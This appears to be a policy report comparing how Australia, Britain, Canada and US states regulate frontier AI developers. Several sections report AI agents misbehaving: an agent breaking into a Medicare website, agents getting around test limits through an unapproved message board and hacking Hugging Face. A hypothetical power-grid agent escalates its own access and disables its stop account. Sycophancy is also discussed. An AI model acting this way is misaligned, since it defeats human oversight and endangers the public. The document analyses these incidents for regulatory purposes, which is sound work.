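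Cooperation with developers was supposed to fill the gap left by the lack of a comprehensive AI law. On 1 April 2026 the government and Anthropic signed an agreement, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). It provides for technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, a commitment that Anthropic (2026) called central to the deal. But it has no legal effect, sets no deadlines and doesn't mention access to unreleased models, so Anthropic would find it hard to breach. The memorandum also rules out any preference for the company in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This is fair to its competitors, but it means that cooperating doesn't help a developer win public contracts.

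The second change began in July with *AI in Australia's interests*, a plan by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton. In it, they announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and a set of AI standards to become law in early 2027, but the detailed commitments were about electricity, water and grid connections for large data centres. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, took the prime minister's accompanying speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

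The speech argued that Australia could set terms because AI needs its land and energy. Shoebridge (2026), in *Australia's AI complacency*, replied that models built in the United States or China can reach Australian computer systems without a data centre in Australia. Australia's bargaining power is therefore limited to companies that want to build there, because a developer that only sells access over the internet doesn't need permission to build.

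The September consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), went a little further with a chapter of conditions for AI training. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that these included incident reporting and other safety conditions for frontier training. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* describes the measures as a pleasant surprise, because experts had been asking for such measures and the government had hardly raised them. Conditions on training in Australia would still not cover developers that train their models elsewhere, as the leading ones do.

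By then the government had learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics website in June. OpenAI reported the breach three months later, by email to a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). On 10 November Albanese announced binding standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models, and a regulator that could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Companies would have to keep their models secure at every stage, reduce major risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment and publish a safety framework. So (2026) lists a sixth duty, to adapt as the rules change with the technology.

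The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst cases of non-compliance. A day later it emerged that ministers were weighing an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, as reported in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

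OpenAI's response is relevant to the British fear that developers will leave. A spokesperson did not threaten to withdraw and said the company would work with the government on drafting the legislation, though that is easy to say before a bill exists. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain by attracting training work. She saw copyright licensing as the main barrier.

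The November duties are still proposals, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, and both they and the regulator need legislation. A duty that starts earlier, on 10 December 2026, matters more to local firms. Neely notes that organisations covered by the Privacy Act must from then on say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Most of those organisations are deployers, so relying on existing law has given companies such as Australian insurers a new AI duty before any frontier developer gets one.

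### The Seoul commitments

Several of the planned Australian duties repeat what developers promised in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

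The promise to publish a framework is a good test of voluntary commitments because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a document existed. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. About 60% of the signatories had therefore kept the simplest part of their commitments more or less on time. The count includes xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months but took six.

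The number had not grown by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall was in practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

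The 65 criteria cover much more than the Seoul text, which is short and general, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a direct test, because its scoring is based on eight promises that companies made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

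The researchers scored what companies had made public, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it, so the true figure for weight security is probably better than 17%. But a government without inspection powers, like the researchers, can't tell a company that protects its weights and says nothing from one that doesn't protect them.

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their overall safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because the institute has a point of view and letter grades depend heavily on the graders' standards. In all of these assessments a few companies do much better than the rest, so asking companies to behave well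 mainly works on developers that were already inclined to.

Some companies don't sign voluntary commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments, though businesses in many countries use their open-weight models. California's duty to publish a framework has applied since January 2026, so a framework published now is no longer good evidence that voluntary commitments work.

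### Reasons to start with guidance

The most obvious advantage of guidance is speed. Singapore had guidance on AI agents in January 2026, while Australia, after a breach in June and a decision in November, will have no statute until 2027 at the earliest. Mistakes in guidance are also easy to undo, as India's two-week advisory showed.

Developers want the freedom to fit safety measures to their own products and business models. CSIS found that the two lightest sets of frontier rules in its comparison were the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, but it didn't conclude that companies want as little safety as possible. Flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows which test for dangerous capabilities is best, because a statute that prescribes today's test could keep companies using it after researchers have found a better one.

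A voluntary approach also helps keep developers' goodwill. This benefit is harder to measure, but Britain's AISI depends on it for early access to models. Local firms benefit too, because a ten-person company can use the parts of Singapore's framework that apply to it and ignore the rest without hiring a lawyer.

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can serve as a trial run for legislation. Safety frameworks began as company policies, became an international promise in Seoul and are now a legal duty in California. CSIS found that the American state bills that copied industry practice passed, while the more demanding ones failed. A country that uses the voluntary period to learn which requests companies can meet will write a better law. A country that never intends to legislate loses this benefit, and companies have less reason to take its guidance seriously.

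### When a company declines

If Australia's AI Safety Institute had asked OpenAI in July whether any of its agents had entered a government system, OpenAI could have answered, said it was still investigating, or ignored the email. Without an answer, the institute could only have asked again under the arrangements then in force. That month, before anyone in Canberra knew about the Medicare breach, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that Australia was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

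Ministers can complain in public, and Albanese took the matter up with OpenAI's chief executive. This works on a company that cares about its standing in the country, but it takes a minister's time, whereas a junior official with a legal power to demand documents could do the same job with a form letter. It can also only happen after the government has found out about the problem.

Competition weakens voluntary promises when they matter most. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep while the model is harmless. Once the model is both dangerous and valuable, a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to a competitor that never made one. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. A law that binds every developer in a market reduces this pressure,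 although a law in a single mid-sized country reduces it only a little.

### Signs that the approach is failing

Late disclosure is the easiest sign to spot when a voluntary commitment is weakening. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The dispute was about what counts as a release, and only the company can settle that when the promise is voluntary. Officials can record the dates when customers first get each model and when its safety report appears, and check whether the gap grows from one model to the next.

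Companies also rewrite their frameworks, sometimes without drawing attention to the changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that OpenAI's April 2025 framework had dropped a requirement to test certain customised versions of models, and that the company's list of changes left this out. Anthropic was more open in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge to stop training a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It kept a narrower promise to delay in some circumstances. The new policy fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control, and no government could hold Anthropic to its old pledge. A regulator can at least save a copy of every version and compare them. California also requires large developers to publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days.

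Selective access is harder to judge, because limiting who gets a dangerous tool can be the responsible choice. Walsh objected that Anthropic did not give its Mythos model to any banks outside the United States, so Australian banks got no help finding their own weaknesses. The release began within weeks of the memorandum with Canberra, which included a commitment to cooperate on safety but no terms on who would get which model. Governments should worry if a developer's partners abroad keep getting tools and findings that its local partners don't, or if access gets worse after a minister criticises the company.

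The clearest sign that voluntary reporting is failing is that the government keeps learning of incidents from journalists, foreign agencies or the victims. A country that starts with guidance can decide beforehand how much of this it will tolerate. For instance, it could publish a draft bill and commit to introducing it if a signatory reports a serious incident more than two weeks late, so that developers know the consequences of not reporting. Australia had no bill ready when OpenAI's email arrived, only a general statement that it would "not hesitate to intervene".

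## Adding AI powers to cyber-security and online-safety laws

Australia had to start drafting after the Medicare breach, but Britain already had a bill in Parliament that could include some AI rules. Ministers had written the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, power grids and water supplies from hackers, and in October 2026 they added a clause about AI agents. Canada similarly wrote duties for chatbots into an online-safety bill that is mostly about social media.

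### What a government saves and what it gives up

Adding AI powers to a bill already in Parliament saves time. Ministers introduced the cyber bill on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The House of Lords agreed the AI clause 348 days later, on 26 October 2026, only a week after ministers tabled it. A new bill introduced on the day they tabled the clause would have reached the same stage in early October 2027 at the cyber bill's pace. Drafting would have added to the delay, since ministers had announced the cyber bill 16 months before they introduced it.

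An existing law also already has regulators with staff and legal powers. The bill amends 2018 regulations that let a regulator send a company an information notice (a binding demand for specific information by a set date), inspect its systems, order it to fix a weakness and fine it. Twelve regulators have these powers, each in its own sector. Staff at Ofgem, the energy regulator, presumably know which computers in a power company's control room could cut off a city's electricity, while a new AI regulator would have to learn this or ask Ofgem.

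The main drawback is limited scope. An amendment has to be relevant to the bill it changes, and this bill is about the security of computer networks. Ministers could use it to deal with an AI agent that shuts down a substation, but not a model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus. India's cyber-security law has the same limit.

Clauses added late also get less scrutiny. MPs began examining the cyber bill line by line on 5 February 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026), eight months before the AI clause existed. A clause added in a bill's last weeks gets a debate or two, with no witnesses and little time for companies to point out mistakes.

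Adding AI powers to a bill can also delay the rest of it. In June 2022 the Canadian government included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in Bill C-27, which was otherwise a reform of privacy law. Critics objected that the AI part left nearly every important definition to later regulations. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when the session ended in January 2025, and the whole bill died. The AI part was one reason for the delay, though not the only one, and Canadians are still waiting for the privacy reform.

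### How AI got into the cyber bill

The idea dates back to the Commons committee. In February, Ben Spencer, a Conservative technology spokesman, proposed that a company reporting an incident should say whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). His proposal also covered failures stopped before they did damage.

In August two members of the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, went further with an amendment that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates, as listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The amendments published that month also included a proposal to make regulated AI services prove that they can neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied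 to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026).

A capable general-purpose model probably could not pass that last test, because a model that finds weaknesses for a defender, as AI did in the code of 18 British departments, can also find them for an attacker. The phrase "an AI product or service" is also very broad, and would cover a medium-sized firm's program for sorting invoices as well as a frontier model. These were decent reasons to reject the amendments as written, but the government could have narrowed the wording to frontier developers. Instead, it refused in early September to bring AI vendors into the bill.

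Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, and promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its clause seven days later, which left little time to consult the operators.

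Smith complained that the clause had arrived at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving a single day for real scrutiny. She is nearly right, but because the bill began in the Commons, MPs must also approve the Lords' additions, usually in one short debate.

The clause imposes no duties yet. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under powers in a statute) and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Parliament can normally approve or reject such rules but can't amend them, and it almost never rejects them. Deciding what counts as an AI agent is a much bigger power than one that the Lords committee examining these powers had already criticised, which would let the minister change by regulation what official reports on cyber law must cover. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing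 that smaller power, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### Losing oversight or control of an agent

Loss of oversight or control of an AI agent triggers the new powers. Oversight and control can fail separately. A water company loses oversight if its agent switches off the logs and nobody can see what the agent is doing, even if it is doing nothing wrong. The company loses control if staff can see everything the agent does but the stop command doesn't work. Ministers will define the terms in secondary legislation, and the clause's effect will depend largely on those definitions.

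Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clear out old files, and it deletes the billing records, which it had permission to do. This is a serious AI failure, but staff could have stopped the agent at any moment if they had noticed, so a narrow definition of "loss of control" would exclude it. A wide definition might include every automated job that runs longer than expected, and regulators would have to search thousands of trivial reports for the few that matter.

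Near misses are harder still. Narayan wants a way to identify and report them, but if a monitoring system blocks an agent's attempt to give itself new permissions, the company has kept control, so on a literal reading it has nothing to report. Ministers could copy Spencer's February wording, which dealt with this by covering failures whose impact somebody had "mitigated or prevented".

Narayan's other aims were to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations and to find out how incidents happen, so that others can learn from them. The powers to pursue these aims could be strong. According to Smith, the government could decide largely for itself when to inspect an AI company or test its systems, order developers to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse.

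The October package would also limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If Telecompaper's summary is complete, British officials could share what they learned about a faulty model with Australia but not with Japan or Singapore, where companies use the same models.

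### Whether the bill covers developers

Smith's description assumes that the bill applies to AI developers, but others read the clause as covering only the essential and digital services that the bill regulates. Whether the clause covers AI developers depends on which companies count as regulated.

The bill covers operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords that it adds data centres above a certain size, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. A regulator can also designate a company as a critical supplier to one of these businesses.

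Training a frontier model doesn't by itself put a company in any of these groups. Google and Microsoft are regulated for their cloud businesses, but those duties concern the security of the cloud and barely cover how a model behaves. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might also count as running a cloud service. Kidron and Clement-Jones evidently didn't think that was clear enough, since they saw a need to add AI services to the list.

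Smith argued that if an energy company or data centre used a model, even an open-weight one, the developer could be designated a critical supplier and so come under the bill. Under the bill as introduced, the company must supply goods or services directly to the regulated business and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting the essential service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

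The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Amendments* includes a proposal from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones to cover companies that supply an operator "through one or more intermediaries". They explained that this would let regulators deal with dependencies beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which implies that the word "directly" limits the unamended bill to those suppliers.

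A developer that sells model access directly to a power company could become a critical supplier. If the power company instead buys an agent from a contractor that rents the model, the developer does not qualify, because it does not supply the power company directly. Smith's open-weight example looks weakest, because a company that downloads a model from a public website has no supply contract with the developer. Once the company has the files, a failure of the developer's computers would not affect it either.

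The government's later behaviour also fits the narrower reading. Six weeks after the Lords agreed the clause, Reynolds was still arguing against legally requiring developers to let outsiders test models before release. That would be odd if he believed ministers had just taken a general power to test them.

The bill therefore doesn't cover developers just because they build frontier AI. A regulator could bring in a developer that sells directly to an essential service, but only case by case and after deciding that the service depends heavily enough on that developer. Ministers could probably go further later, because the bill also lets them add new kinds of activity by secondary legislation. This would mean regulating a whole new industry through rules that Parliament can't amend.

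### A power company loses control of its agent

A British electricity distributor with a few million customers might use an AI agent to plan maintenance and reroute power around the lines that engineers are working on. A large IT contractor might build and run the agent, renting the underlying model from a cloud company that resells it for an American developer.

One night the agent falls behind schedule. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to give itself access to the switching system, and disables the account staff would have used to stop it. Engineers regain control after forty minutes by cutting the network connection, but by then 200,000 homes have lost power.

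| Company | Position under the bill | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity distributor | Operator of an essential service | A report to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, answers to the regulator's questions, and evidence that it had managed the risk |
| IT contractor | Managed service provider, regulated if medium or large | A report of its own if the incident affected the service it runs, and a warning to affected customers |
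| Cloud company | Regulated digital service | Probably nothing, if its own systems worked normally |
| AI developer | Outside the bill unless a regulator has designated it | Nothing to the regulator, and to its customers only what the contracts require |

The distributor would have to report this even without the AI clause, because its network failed and homes lost power. The clause matters more if the engineers cut the connection after two minutes and nobody loses power. The only incident would then be the loss of control, and the regulations could still require the distributor to report it.

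Ofgem now wants to know why the agent searched for passwords, so it sends the distributor an information notice. The distributor doesn't know and asks the contractor, who can show the instructions the agent received and the tools it had. Neither company can tell whether the model did the same thing in the developer's own tests, or whether a power company in Ohio reported the same behaviour last month. The developer may know both, but Ofgem has no power to make it answer. The contractor may have no right to an answer either, because its agreement is with the cloud company.

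If the distributor had bought the model directly, Ofgem could have designated the developer before the incident and could now question it. Designating the developer afterwards would help only with future incidents. If the model were a downloaded open-weight one, the distributor and its contractor would have to handle the incident themselves.

Under the plans that MLex reported in August, ministers may get a blunter power to order essential services to stop using technology from a supplier that they consider a national security risk. The developer would lose a customer, but the distributor would have to plan its maintenance by hand until it found another model. Fines go to the state, so the 200,000 households could get compensation only under the ordinary rules about payments for power cuts.

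The arrangement works even less well when the agent comes from outside. Suppose a developer is testing an agent in California and it breaks into the distributor's network, much as an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare website. The distributor must report the break-in, but the developer that lost control of the agent doesn't have to report to the British regulator. If the agent breaks into a government department's website, there may be no report from anyone, because the bill doesn't regulate central government departments as such.

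An easy partial remedy would be to forbid an essential service from giving an agent access to its control systems unless every supplier in the chain, including the developer, has agreed by contract to answer the regulator's questions. British banks already work under a similar rule. When a bank outsources important work, its contract must give the regulator access to information held by the supplier. A developer could refuse to sign, but it would then lose the business of every power company, hospital and water supplier in the country. That might not be much money to a frontier developer, so the rule could leave some operators without the best models. The rule also wouldn't cover agents that enter an operator's systems without its permission.

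### Canada's duty to act responsibly

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June 2026, puts the companies behind AI chatbots under a "duty to act responsibly", as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The phrase comes from a 2024 online harms bill, which died in the same January 2025 shutdown as the AI act. The 2024 bill would have made social media companies assess and reduce the risk of users seeing certain kinds of harmful content, such as posts that incite violence or push a child towards self-harm. They would also have had to let people flag posts and block other users, and to file a plan describing what they had done.

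Chatbots don't fit that model well, because the company's own product writes the harmful message, in a private conversation that no other user can flag. C-34 therefore also covers the chatbot's own behaviour. Canadians had a recent reason to care about C-34's rule on disclosing when companies report users in crisis. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police.

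Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, called the bill a good first step but thought, like Geist, that much would depend on details still to be settled. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said the government would need to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. A chatbot that agrees with a delusional user may never write a sentence that anyone would classify as harmful content, and it agrees because of how the developer trained the model. The duty about harmful behaviour could cover sycophancy, but only if the regulations or the regulator treats it as a harm.

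A separate bill to update Canada's privacy law covers personal information, including what people tell a chatbot, but it imposes no general duty to make chatbots safe. *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed the Canadian Digital Safety Commission as part of the privacy update, and that the commission would also implement the Safe Social Media Act. The commission could issue binding orders and impose fines.

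Those powers would be a real change. The existing privacy commissioner found that X had broken the law over deepfakes made with its Grok chatbot, but can't fine a company for that and must go to court for a binding order. Solomon told a conference in Montréal that the new body would be "not just a regulator that can name and shame". Combining privacy and online safety also makes sense for chatbots, since one investigation may need to establish both what the chatbot told a teenager and what the company did with her messages. But there will be a great many complaints about social media, and they could take up all the staff.

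### Dangers beyond harm to users

One clear advantage of Canada's bill over Britain's is that its duty on chatbot companies applies directly to several frontier developers, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok), without anyone having to designate them. But the duty covers them only as providers of a service to the public, and only for a limited set of harms.

The duty probably protects some people who never use a chatbot. If a student asks one for help planning an attack on his school, a company that reduces the risk of violent content also protects the other students. The duty is much less likely to apply when a developer's unreleased agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital's network in Toronto, because there is no public chatbot and no user. If the agent copies patient records, privacy law applies, but its duties fall first on the hospital that held them. Neither bill offers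 much protection if the agent switches off the ventilation without copying anything.

The same gap appears when a pipeline company runs an agent on the model behind ChatGPT, because the company isn't offering a chatbot to the public. A Canadian counterpart to the British clause would belong in a different bill, C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025 to protect vital systems such as pipelines and telecoms from cyber attacks. Canada would then have chatbot, agent and privacy duties in three separate laws, but still no one would have the right to examine a model before its release.

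Amending a law works best when the companies it already covers can prevent the harm. A power company can prevent its AI agent from reaching the switching system, so the British clause is a sensible way to make it do so. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager, so C-34 is right to give it that duty. Neither law suits dangers that arise inside a developer during training or testing. Better regulations won't help much, because ministers can only use the powers that the statute gives them.

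### Signs that the powers are in the wrong place

Governments can easily create designation powers and then leave them unused. Since January 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate technology companies as critical to the financial system, which puts them under direct supervision. A year later it had designated none. If no AI developer has been designated a critical supplier a year after the new cyber rules take effect, while power companies and hospitals are running agents on two or three American models, the route that Smith worried about will have had no practical effect.

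Incident reports will show whether regulators can trace incidents to their cause. A regulator could publish each year how many investigations ended because a supplier outside the law didn't answer. Three or four such cases would be a good argument for a duty on developers. A year with no reports might mean that agents are behaving well, but it might also mean that the definition of "loss of control" is too narrow. Officials should first check for incidents in the press and in AISI's test results.

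In Canada, the commission's early cases will probably be about children, intimate images and people in crisis. The government wrote C-34 for those problems, so this focus would be a success, but it would become a failure if ministers began to cite the bill as their answer to AI agents that hack into hospitals.

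## A separate law for frontier developers

A separate statute would put duties on companies because they train frontier models, which neither Britain's cyber bill nor Canada's C-34 does. The usual proposal is a short law that gives a few duties to the handful of most capable developers. It leaves job-screening software, medical devices and other AI to existing law, and a bank that rents a model would have no new duties.

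A law for perhaps ten companies needs only a small regulator, but it does nothing about many of the harms people complain of. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. A frontier law would not cover either kind of system. A second AI bill could, but Parliament has not yet passed a first and probably lacks time for both.

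### California's SB 53

California's law is the most useful one to copy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its requirements took effect in January 2026. The strictest requirements apply only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so each company chooses its own commitments,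 and the state can fine it for breaking them.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't see these summaries, but foreign governments would probably value them more than anything else the law produces, because they concern models that no customer has used.

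The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law. A contractor or salesperson who found evidence of such a danger or breach would have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

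SB 53 does not require approval before release, give government testers the right to examine a model, or provide compensation for victims. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. In principle, a developer could publish a framework that tolerates a lot of risk, release a dangerous model in line with it, and still comply with the law.

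New York's RAISE Act is similar, though the version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated most of this away before signing the act that December.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
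| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Same |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

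New York also requires incident reports sooner than California does. Its new office may be the more important difference, because it can make rules and charge developers for its running costs, while California gave the job to an agency that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

### The first year of compliance

Anthropic published a framework for California in December 2025 and kept it separate from its older voluntary policy, which it said could go further than the law. This is sensible legal practice, but it lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in a document the state can't easily enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train models without adequate safeguards. That pledge was part of the voluntary policy, so SB 53 probably gave California no way to object.

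The first public allegation of a breach came the same month, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a high cyber-security risk. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the extra safeguards its own framework required in case such a model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, would not say whether he was investigating.

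SB 53 made this a legal dispute instead of just an argument about a broken promise. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and had the first chance to interpret it. A $1 million fine wouldn't have hurt much either, since OpenAI earned that much about every 40 minutes in 2025. If developers keep changing "we will" to "we may" in new versions of their frameworks, they are weakening their duties without violating them.

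A British or Australian copy of SB 53 would add little public information, because anyone can already read the Californian documents online, but it would give the government confidential reports on internal use, incident reports, and the power to punish false statements. It would also protect the country if California's law were struck down or overridden. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House wants a federal law to override them. If either effort succeeds, American developers' frameworks could become voluntary again for countries that relied on California's law.

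### Why frontier laws stall

California passed its frontier AI law on the second attempt. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, and his stated reason was that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Companies had also lobbied hard against it. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a British MP said that "intense lobbying killed" the bill and warned that Britain would face the same. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, and a year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, which had been one of the most disputed requirements in SB 1047. So lobbying probably did more to weaken California's law than to prevent it.

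Britain has no law of either kind. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without announcing a bill. Keir Starmer's government worked on a short bill that would have required developers to hand over their models to AISI for testing and made AISI an independent statutory body. According to the Guardian, ministers delayed the bill in early 2025 because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

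By that June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a much broader bill that would also cover copyright, after a long fight in the Lords over AI companies' use of artists' work. This meant that a fairly simple testing duty had to wait for the music and technology industries to reach a settlement. Kyle left the department in September 2025. In January 2026, when an MP asked what safeguards the government planned, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed existing laws and the work of AISI. In September, Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that the government still had not introduced a bill.

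By early that month Andy Burnham's new government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had drafted the plans, and divided responsibility for AI between the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The plan had lapsed well before then, but the reorganisation will make it harder to revive.

Meanwhile, pressure for a law had grown. In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to Byrne later that month, Narayan (2026) said that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under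 consideration", which does not commit him to any of them.

People who want a law also disagree about which one. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. In the June Lords debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Holmes suggested a bill covering every sector, and another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence before any bill. Both proposals have merit, but each would take longer than the short bill that ministers had in 2024.

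### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's failed act was much broader than a short frontier law and would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems across the private sector. Companies responsible for these systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, check that their safeguards worked, publish a plain description of each system and tell the minister about serious harm. Fines for the worst offences could have reached 5% of worldwide revenue.

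The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to regulations, which the government expected to take at least two years after the bill passed. MPs would have voted without knowing which systems the law covered, and companies couldn't have known whether it applied to them until the regulations were made. Critics also objected that the bill exempted the government's own AI and counted harm to individuals but not to groups or to democracy. The minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would have enforced the act, with a commissioner from his own department. The minister had held no public consultation before introducing the bill.

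ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments answered some of the criticism, but they left the committee with something close to a new bill to study, and the committee had not finished when the session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would not bring the old bill back as it stood.

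Parliament has to delegate some details, because it can't vote on every new test for dangerous capabilities. Canada's mistake was to delegate the decision about whom the law would cover. A frontier statute can itself define which kind of company it covers and what those companies must do, and leave test methods and reporting forms to ministers or a regulator. Opponents then have less reason to fear the worst about later regulations.

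### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed British case for legislation is the report that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee had begun its hearings only five weeks earlier. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

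1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
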